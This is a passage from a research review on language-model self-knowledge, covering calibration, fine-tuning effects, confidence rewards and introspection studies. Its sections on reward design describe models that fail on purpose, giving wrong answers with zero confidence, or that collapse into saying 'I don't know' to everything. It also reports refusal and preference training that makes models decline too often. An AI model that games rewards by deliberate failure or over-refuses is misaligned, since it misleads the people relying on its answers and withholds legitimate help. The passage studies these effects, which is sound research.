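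Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this habit more directly on Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that a model can reduce its error on questions it can't answer by learning the typical response to them. In one experiment, the answer to every unfamiliar multiple-choice question in the training data was either B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, but it still favoured the right answer on familiar questions.

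In another experiment, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on trivia questions, with the unfamiliar ones labelled "I don't know". The model then gave this answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels regardless of familiarity, how often the model said "I don't know" no longer depended on how familiar the question was.

The model must have had some signal of familiarity to behave differently on unfamiliar questions, and training determined how it responded to that signal. This is better evidence that the signal survives fine-tuning than the FalseQA probes are, because Kang and colleagues defined familiarity by how well the pretrained model answered. But they didn't measure whether training had weakened the signal.

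### Lost facts and learned habits

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the accuracy loss that Gekhman and colleagues had observed, this time in three open models, and found another cause for it. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. It stayed stable when training included only known facts.

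Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model which countries made-up places were in. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning about codes never reduced it by more than 4. Both kinds of training reward answering about unfamiliar things, so a general habit of answering can't explain the difference. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts when the names involved have similar hidden states.

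This doesn't rule out the habit Kang and colleagues described, of guessing when a question is unfamiliar. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model used to answer correctly, whereas the habit concerns questions it could never answer. A model may both lose old facts through interference and learn to guess.

Becker and colleagues provide recent evidence for the second effect. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary replies, and varied only whether the base model could consistently recall the facts in the ordinary replies. When all of those facts were known, the fine-tuned model declined to write 214 of 500 biographies. It declined 13 when half were unknown and 4 when all were unknown. The same refusal examples had almost no effect once the ordinary replies stated facts the model didn't know.

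Interference might also damage the familiarity signal itself. Kaplan and colleagues tracked hidden states at the last token of real place names in a middle layer, about where other researchers have found familiarity signals. They measured drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and current states. Drift reached about 5% early in training whatever the new names looked like. It then rose to about 11% when the new names were realistic but stayed near 5% when they were codes.

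Drift in hidden states doesn't by itself show damage, because any fine-tuning causes it. Zolfaghari could tell two models apart almost perfectly from the first layer after they were fine-tuned with LoRA on unrelated random data. Kaplan and colleagues also tested recall, not familiarity. A penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier version limited the loss of known facts to about 2 points and kept drift near 5%. It would therefore be worth testing whether the penalty also protects the familiarity signal.

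### The signal, the threshold or both

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgements of their own knowledge before and after fine-tuning. The researchers asked the models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Training on new facts raised accuracy in all seven models tested but lowered the AUROC of these judgements in six.

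The fall in AUROC varied greatly between models. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. The other five falls were 0.042 or less, and some of those may be noise. In a supplementary experiment, AUROC also dropped sharply in Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.74 to 0.59, but again changed little in the 14B and 32B versions. Larger models may therefore be more robust, at least in this family.

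A change in threshold can't explain a lower AUROC, but the model might still hold the information without using it when choosing between "Yes" and "No". To test that, we need a measure that doesn't rely on what the model says about itself, such as the probability it gives to its own answer. Fu and colleagues report this for Qwen2.5 7B after two kinds of fine-tuning. The standard kind trained it on the correct answers, while a gentler kind corrected only the wrong part of answers the model had written itself. All the figures are for questions it hadn't seen in training:

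| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy | AUROC of "Yes" judgement | AUROC of answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| After standard fine-tuning | 55% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| After gentler fine-tuning | 68% | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Both measures fell, even when accuracy held up. This counts against the view that fine-tuning damages only the expression of the internal signal. However, answer probabilities are also outputs, and a probe might still find the information in the hidden states.

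After the gentler training, the model's threshold for claiming to know an answer also rose. It claimed to know 72% of the answers it got right, down from 88%, and 60% of those it got wrong, down from 68%. Its sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.69 to 0.32.

In another test, Fu and colleagues trained an add-on to make the yes/no judgement, then left it unchanged while they taught the model two more batches of facts. The add-on's AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.75, but the share of wrong answers that the model claimed to know rose from 46% to 75%. The score still ranked answers fairly well, but a developer who kept a threshold set before the update could get many more false claims of knowledge.

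Training the models on the judgements themselves, after training on the new facts, raised AUROC above its original level in all seven. Like the recovery after 60 updates, this could mean either that the signal had survived or that the models had learned a new one.

### Preference training and compression

Developers also train chat models on preferences, by rewarding replies that people or other models judge to be better. There is less direct evidence about how this affects self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Adjusting the temperature of its output probabilities largely corrected this, so much of the damage was to the model's level of confidence.

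Preference training can also make a model decline more often. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3 7B saved at different stages of training. Before preference training, the model declined to write 9 of 500 biographies, and evidence supported 31% of the claims in the rest. Afterwards, it declined 200, and the share of supported claims rose to 46%. The total number of supported claims also rose, which greater caution alone wouldn't cause, but the biographies it did write were also longer. On a test with a wider range of subjects, the share of supported claims hardly changed. Becker and colleagues didn't record the models' confidence, so these results don't measure calibration.

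The direction of the effect probably depends on what the training rewards. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a common method for preference training, and gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It learned to abstain on those questions when abstaining scored 0, which meant that answering had a positive expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%.

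*Quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, can also change confidence without further training. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 trivia questions, at 16 bits per weight and at about 5. Four subjects ranked in completely different orders on the M-ratio, which is meant to correct self-knowledge scores for difficulty. Arts and literature ranked first in the 16-bit version, at 1.54, and last in the compressed version, at 0.61.

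However, the AUROCs kept the same order, and none changed by more than 0.04. The reshuffling probably comes from the M-ratio, which is unreliable for questions without two fixed alternatives. Compression seems to have left the model's ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones largely intact, though a test of one model on four subjects can't rule out a real effect. Earlier studies that Cacioli reviews found that stronger compression, to 4 bits, lowered confidence in correct answers and worsened calibration.

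## Can self-knowledge be trained without adding knowledge?

Fine-tuning on new facts can accidentally weaken a model's self-knowledge, but developers can also try to improve it deliberately. This is a stronger test of whether self-knowledge is separate from factual knowledge than comparing existing models, which usually differ in size, data and training. An experimenter who trains a single model can try to change only its self-knowledge. If the model then gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on new questions, but no better at answering them, that is good evidence that the two are separate. The evidence is stronger if other training raises accuracy without improving self-knowledge.

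Greater caution shouldn't count as an improvement, so the scores that matter here are d′ and AUROC.

### Two questions, one reward

Park and colleagues train the model with the same two conversations they use in their test, one for the answer and one for the claim to know it. The second conversation doesn't contain the model's answer, so the model can't simply judge how plausible that answer looks.

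They trained the models with an *evolution strategy*, which tries out random changes instead of calculating how each weight should change. In each round, they made 32 copies of the model, added a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and scored the copies on 256 questions. They then updated the model:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised score × noise)

Here α is the step size. The update moves the weights towards the noise of copies that scored above average and away from the noise of those that scored below. Park and colleagues repeated this 750 times.

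A copy earned 2 points if it claimed to know the answer and was right, 0 if it claimed to know and was wrong, and 1 if it denied knowing, whether or not its answer was right. This is the same as giving one point for a correct answer and another for a claim that matched whether the answer was correct.

Rewarding agreement alone would encourage deliberate mistakes. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 points for trying to answer and claiming to know, but it can guarantee a full point by giving a wrong answer and saying it doesn't know. When Park and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model answered "I don't know" to everything and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Training with smaller steps avoided the collapse and raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.65, but accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%.

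The combined reward removes this incentive. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, answering honestly and claiming to know earns 1.2 points on average, while failing on purpose earns 1. Below 50%, the model does best by denying that it knows, which earns 1 point whether its answer is right or wrong. So the reward never favours a deliberate mistake, but it gives the model little incentive to try on questions it will probably get wrong.

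### Better self-knowledge at the same accuracy

With the combined reward, d′ in Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 42.86% to 41.86%. The model claimed to know 58% of the answers it got right both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it claimed to know fell from 50% to 23%. Greater caution alone would have lowered both rates, so the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

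Results for the other models are less clean, because accuracy often rose as well:

| Model | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% → 41.9% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.7% → 55.6% | 0.20 → 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% → 51.2% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5% → 55.6% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% → 60.7% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 46.8% → 59.1% | 0.21 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.0% → 76.2% | 0.90 → 0.95 |

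In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy rose from 35.67% to 51.20%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether self-knowledge improved separately. The model probably didn't learn many new facts. Before training it was less accurate than the 1.5B version, which suggests it was failing to give answers it already had. Its accuracy also rose by about 16 points on FreebaseQA, which Park and colleagues didn't use in training.

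A comparison method gives clearer evidence for this model. Park and colleagues also trained it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled replies and reinforces the better ones. Its d′ rose from 0.29 to 0.87, while its accuracy hardly changed (35.67% before, 35.01% after). GRPO also worked fairly well on the 1.5B model, where they compared more methods:

| Training of Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | Right answers it claimed to know | Wrong answers it claimed to know | d′ |
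|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Supervised yes/no labels | 38.8% | 30% | 18% | 0.40 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 42.9% | 47% | 35% | 0.31 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 42.8% | 51% | 25% | 0.70 |
| Evolution strategy | 41.9% | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |

The supervised version followed the approach behind P(IK), the trained "I know" estimate from Kadavath and colleagues, and mostly made the model more cautious. Park and colleagues argue that an evolution strategy suits this task because ordinary gradient methods can't directly link behaviour in two separate conversations. The evolution strategy gave the best result and needed less than a quarter of GRPO's computing time. But GRPO also improved self-knowledge, so an evolution strategy isn't required.

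The trained 1.5B model had about the same d′ as GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not receive this training, though its accuracy was less than half theirs. Its d′ was well above that of Gemini 3 Flash, which had a d′ of 0.68 despite answering 92.68% of questions correctly. This doesn't show that the small model is better than Gemini at judging itself in general, because the small model had trained on the same kind of question and Gemini's few errors may be harder to notice.

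All seven models ended with a d′ between 0.88 and 1.02, regardless of where they started. Qwen2.5 14B began close to that level and gained little. One explanation is that training connects a model's claims to information it already had, and that the question alone is only a limited guide to whether the answer will be right. After training, the three smaller Qwen2.5 models had an AUROC of about 0.75. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got 0.73 to 0.83 on trivia with probes that read the hidden states of models without this training before they answered. The comparison is rough because the models differed.

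### Other questions, languages and invented facts

A model could improve on one set of trivia by learning which topics it usually gets wrong. Park and colleagues checked for this by testing the trained models on three other sets of factual questions without further training. In the 1.5B model, d′ rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, from 0.19 to 0.79 on Natural Questions and from 0.39 to 0.66 on WebQuestions, while accuracy fell by about 2 points on each. The gains therefore aren't specific to the training set, but the models could still have learned which topics are hard, and that could also help on other trivia.

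Transfer to reasoning was weaker, as it was for the probes Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.22 in the 1.5B model and from 0.19 to 0.53 in the 7B model.

The same 1.5B model, trained only in English, also improved its d′ in Chinese (0.08 to 0.29), Korean (0.27 to 0.42) and Spanish (0.49 to 0.63). These gains are small, and d′ is hard to estimate precisely here because the model answered only 2% to 8% of the questions correctly in these languages.

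One control used fictional events. As described earlier, teaching Qwen2.5 1.5B about these events raised its accuracy on them to 52% but left its d′ at 0.20. Park and colleagues then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, d′ rose to 0.65 and accuracy barely changed, at 51%, although the model had not been trained to judge its knowledge of those events. It couldn't have based its judgments on the events' fame or on anything it had read about them in pretraining.

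The model might still have relied on familiarity from the fine-tuning. Park and colleagues taught it half of the question-and-answer pairs, and it then answered about half of the questions correctly. If the test included both halves, the model could have scored well by recognising the questions it had seen. A stricter test would compare questions that the model saw equally often but did not learn equally well. GRPO and PPO can't provide this comparison, because both made the model forget nearly all the invented facts.

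### Is there a dedicated subnetwork?

An evolution strategy changes every weight, but the largest changes produced most of the gain. When Park and colleagues applied only the largest 10% of the changes to the original 1.5B model, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.75, about three-quarters of the full improvement. Applying the largest 10% also raised d′ from 0.29 to 0.86 in the 3B model and from 0.64 to 0.89 in the 7B model. When they applied the smallest changes first, d′ hardly changed until they reached 60%. Park and colleagues suggest that the models may have a specialised subnetwork for self-knowledge.

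This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because large changes should matter more than small ones in any network. The method builds its update by adding up random noise, so the changes to the weights may roughly follow a bell curve. If they do, the largest 10% make up about 44% of the total squared change, and the smallest 60% make up about 13%. We would then expect a small share of the weights to account for much of the gain even if self-knowledge had no special location in the network.

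The important weights also weren't concentrated in particular layers or types of component. In the 1.5B model, 10% of the weights is still about 150 million. To show that a dedicated subnetwork exists, researchers would need to find mostly the same weights in repeated training runs. They would also need to show that undoing the changes training made to those weights damages self-knowledge but not recall or other abilities, and that undoing equally large changes elsewhere doesn't damage self-knowledge.

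### Learning from graded answers

Earlier methods trained models on examples of right and wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues graded answers from six open models and trained small add-ons to predict whether each answer was correct. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked nearly as well as training on 20,000. The original model still gave the answers, and the version with the add-on only judged them, so this training couldn't add facts to the answers.

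The method improved both calibration and AUROC, and it worked on subjects almost absent from its training data. It also carried over between multiple-choice and open questions, though less well from multiple-choice to open. When Park and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5 1.5B, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.43 and accuracy fell by about 1 point. In the 7B version, d′ rose from 0.64 to 0.77. These gains in discrimination were much smaller than the method's gains in calibration.

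It is less clear that the add-ons learn self-knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, trained in this way, predicted LLaMA-2 7B's correctness better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own, even without access to LLaMA-2's hidden states. In another test, they replaced the models' answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so an add-on could learn only which questions the models tended to get wrong. It predicted correctness about as well as a probe on the unchanged model, but much worse than an add-on trained on the real answers. The add-on trained on real answers had therefore learned something about how answers fit questions, as well as which questions are hard.

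Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) provide evidence from larger models in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B and measured how often each model repeated its most common answer. For example, if answers repeated 80% of the time were right 70% of the time, the model was trained to give those answers with about 70% confidence. The training therefore never included a correct answer that the model hadn't produced itself.

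GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by an average of 0.17 on new questions from the training subjects, while its accuracy changed by a statistically insignificant 1 point. On GSM8K maths problems, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The gains were smaller on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions.

However, training models to give a confidence score didn't reliably help them choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training them to choose didn't reliably improve their confidence scores. If training had improved a single internal estimate used for both tasks, we would expect it to help with both. It may instead have taught each model a particular way to report information it already had. Training on both tasks together produced broader gains, but Liu and colleagues still say it is an open question whether models can learn self-knowledge as a general skill.

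### Learning to refuse

Refusal training targets abstention more directly. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has the model answer each training question once. It then fine-tunes the model on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured success with *average precision*, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the share of correct ones above each cut-off. Their method usually beat ordinary fine-tuning, but not always on new subjects. On one set of factual questions, it raised LLaMA-13B's score from 64% to 77% but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78% to 75%. Average precision also rises with accuracy, because a random ranking scores about the same as the share of answers that are correct. A model could therefore score higher by answering more questions correctly, without getting better at judging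 its answers.

When Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning to the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, average precision rose from 15% to 93%, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. A negative d′ means that the model was more likely to claim to know an answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Its accuracy fell from 43% to 21%, and it claimed to know so rarely that raw agreement reached 78.5%, slightly less than if it had always said it didn't know. R-Tuning trains the model to say whether it is sure after it has answered, whereas Park and colleagues asked in a separate conversation. The model may have learned to judge its answers only in the trained format, without learning to predict in another format whether they would be correct.

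Training models to replace uncertain answers with "I don't know" has also made them refuse too often. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces part of this problem to contradictory labels. Two questions may have very similar hidden states but fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for knowledge, so one keeps its answer and the other is labelled "I don't know". The model then tends to treat known questions that resemble the second as unknown. This shifts the threshold for answering, much as restoring Shi and colleagues' selected neurons did on two of the three tests examined earlier.

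### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually rewards only correct answers, so it encourages guessing just as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1, and added a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right does best by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² increases with p, the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.6, an honest answer earns 0.36 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns nothing.

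They trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA and then tested it on those questions and on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.68 |

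The correctness reward raised accuracy by 23 points on HotpotQA but left the model's stated confidence useless for picking out its right answers. Adding the confidence term kept accuracy almost the same and made stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement carried over to other datasets, including trivia, maths and science, so this method did more than move the threshold.

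Damani and colleagues had removed some of the relevant paragraphs from the HotpotQA questions, so the model trained with the confidence reward probably learned partly to notice missing information. On these questions, the average token probability of the answer from the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the other model's stated confidence. The confidence reward may therefore have mainly taught the model to express information it already had. On the other datasets, token probability had an AUROC of only 0.60, so the reward probably did more than that.

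If a reward combines correctness with a Brier penalty, giving correctness too little weight can make it better for a model to fail on purpose. When developers reward only low Brier error, a model can get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this reward drove the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B to nearly zero. They also tested a reward that kept the one point for a correct answer but doubled the Brier penalty. Under that reward, a model that tries to answer correctly and honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below 50%, so on hard questions the model does better by failing on purpose with zero confidence, which scores zero.

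Compared with training for correctness alone, this reward lowered accuracy on a modified version of HotpotQA from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty did little harm to accuracy on one set of maths problems but made it collapse on another. But a model that answers "Unknown" mostly on hard questions must have some information about which ones it is likely to get wrong. Tan and colleagues also showed that rewards with no incentive to fail can still make a model systematically over- or underconfident, which changes its threshold without necessarily changing its discrimination.

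Stated confidence is also hard to train because, as Dai and Wang found, models use so few values. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that a model produces, so it can do little to teach low confidence to a model that never expresses it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes supervised training on a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) directly trains a separate confidence output instead of using numbers written as text. This gave the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared on maths and code.

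Another approach changes the answers themselves. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model's sampled answers for agreeing with one another when they are correct and for disagreeing when they are wrong, then measures confidence from how much new answers vary. This improved both calibration and AUROC. The training makes errors easier for an observer to detect, but it doesn't require the model to report anything about its own knowledge.

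### More accuracy without more self-knowledge

Training for accuracy alone is also evidence that the two can be trained separately. When Park and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 1.5B only for correct answers, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.2% and d′ only from 0.20 to 0.24. That accuracy gain is too small for a strong test, but the correctness reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* raised accuracy much more without improving discrimination.

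*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found a similar pattern with several ways of estimating confidence. Reinforcement learning for accuracy raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting. AUROC mostly changed little in two Qwen models and often fell substantially in Llama 3.1 8B, especially on trivia. Many of the models still became better at *selective answering*, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. That improvement isn't evidence of better self-knowledge, because the models made fewer errors overall, which could outweigh a poorer ranking of those errors.

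When a method trains both abilities together, it can be hard to separate gains in self-knowledge from gains in factual knowledge. *Know More, Know Clearer* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) first taught models facts from retrieved passages, then trained them to be more certain when right and less certain when wrong. The second stage also raised accuracy, so the results don't show how much self-knowledge improved independently of factual knowledge.

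## Does a model's "I don't know" report its internal state, and can honesty methods rely on it?

Training can make a model much better at telling which questions it will answer correctly, but this improvement could come about in two ways. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" when asked who won a rowing medal in 1956. It may be reporting a failure to recall the name, or it may have learned that it usually gets questions about old medals wrong. Only the first is *introspection*, in which the state that a report describes also causes the report. The second is a prediction that anyone could make from a record of the model's past answers.

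For a user deciding which answers to check, an accurate guess about what the model knows is as useful as introspection until that knowledge changes. If fine-tuning adds or disrupts facts, a guess based on the model's earlier record will be out of date, but a report caused by the model's present state should change with that state.

### What would make the report introspective?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must also depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The influence must be internal, which excludes a model that draws conclusions from reading its own earlier answers. Finally, the model must represent that it is in this state, not just convert the state into words.

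A model that says "I don't know" to every question about minor athletes will usually be accurate, but it fails the second condition if it could have answered some of them. The fourth condition is the hardest to test because weak recall might make "I don't know" the most likely output even if the model doesn't represent its own ignorance.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, explain why accurate reports can't settle that last point. A model uses its hidden states to label a film review as positive, but nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeded a certain length. The message could be reliable and caused by the hidden state, yet nothing in the system would represent that state as its own. A rule like this might still satisfy a developer who only wants fewer false answers,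 if it tracked failures of recall.

### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for *privileged access*, or knowing something about oneself better than an outside observer could predict it from the same evidence. They asked a model to predict a property of its reply to a prompt, such as the reply's second letter, without writing the reply first. They fine-tuned the model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If both models relied only on these examples, neither should have been consistently better at predicting the first model's behaviour on new tasks.

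Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. They then trained GPT-4o on replies from Claude, which changed its behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they hadn't trained it to predict the new behaviour.

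The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user challenged it (76.5% against 74.5%). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model partly computes its reply and then extracts the property being predicted, which would be difficult with a long reply. Singh and colleagues point out that such a process gives privileged access without requiring the model to represent its own states.

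Whether an answer will be correct is harder to predict than its second letter, because correctness depends on the world as well as the model. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had only a small advantage in predicting their own correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time.

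This tie is weak evidence against privileged access. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting that it would be right would have done about as well as either model. When Xiao and colleagues also showed both models Llama's replies, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because it knew more of the right answers, which doesn't require access to either model's internal state.

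*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) identified another reason such tests might miss privileged access. Models of similar size tend to get the same questions right, and the three models tested agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A probe that detects one model's success from its hidden states can therefore also predict another model's success. On complete test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage over probes on other models'.

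The result changed when Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the other model's did in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. They had no consistent advantage in maths. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a signal that depends on what each model can recall.

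The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because selecting questions where the two models disagree could exaggerate it. If a probe has learned to use signs that the outside model will succeed, those signs are misleading on these questions. Still, there would be no gap if hidden states reflected only how hard a question is for any model, so the experiment is good evidence that models hold some private information about their factual success. It doesn't show that they use this information when they say "I don't know", because Ashuach and colleagues trained probes and didn't ask the models for reports.

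Research on other kinds of behaviour is also divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on claims about their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in leading models.

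Similarity between models may explain some of the positive results. According to Lindsey, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that this explained their advantage in predicting themselves, since every model is most similar to itself.

### Recognising a name without looking inward

Even real privileged access could come from something simpler than introspection. Lindsey illustrates this with the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which familiar names switched off a default tendency to decline to answer. The mechanism that detected whether Claude knew a name appeared to operate separately from the one that retrieved facts about the person. Claude could therefore answer "Do I know this person?" using only the first mechanism. Lindsey calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection"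 for access to a model's own internal states.

Suppose researchers deleted everything Claude knew about Michael Jordan's career but left it able to recognise his name. Claude should then deny knowing his sport if its claim to know depends on retrieving the fact, but should keep making the claim if it depends only on recognising the name. Something similar happened without any such deletion when Claude wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy.

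Whether the argument works depends on what "I don't know" describes. Familiarity is an internal state, so if unfamiliarity causes the words, they meet Lindsey's second condition when they mean "I don't recognise this name", but not when they mean "I can't retrieve this fact". Users usually want to know about the fact, but a recognition circuit only detects whether the name is familiar.

A circuit like this could still pass a test for privileged access. Models learn different names during training, so an outsider can't fully predict a model's familiarity signal. Even if a model predicts its own correctness better than an outsider can, that doesn't show that it monitors its recall.

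Lindsey's main experiments test whether a model's reports can depend on its internal states at all. Using a method called *concept injection*, Lindsey adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's hidden states and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It also reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Some reports therefore depend on internal states, though most attempts failed.

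These results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they might seem, because a model could succeed by detecting that something is unusual without identifying what happened to it. Singh and colleagues tested this by using only the prompt to push four open models towards a concept. The models often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of a prompt.

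Some injections also leave an obvious trace. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. Early in the model's training, a linear probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). After full pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A model might learn to report a trace this easy to detect without being able to report whether it has recalled a fact.

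Chat training may also discourage a model from reporting something it can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced Gemma 3 27B's ability to detect injections to features that promote the answer "No" by default and other features that suppress them when there is an injection. Claude has a similar default that familiar names switch off. Removing Gemma's direction for refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

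None of these experiments ran the most relevant test of introspection about knowledge, which would be to change whether a model can recall a fact and then check whether its "I don't know" answers change too.

### What models say about their own strengths

Users and developers also ask models broader questions, such as how good they are at medicine. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's answers to such questions are specific to that model. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of bias, flattery, rule-breaking and accuracy by school subject. They then asked each model to predict its own results and, as a control, asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

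The table shows correlations between predicted and actual results, where 0 means no relation and 1 is perfect:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy by subject | Average of nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a general description | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI in general | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| The model, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The same, about AI in general | 0.40 | 0.28 |
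| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured results, averaged | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions improved predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The average of other models' self-predictions fitted a model's behaviour better than its own self-predictions did, though averaging gives the group an advantage by removing noise. In a fairer comparison, which matched each model's predictions against one model's behaviour at a time, the predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

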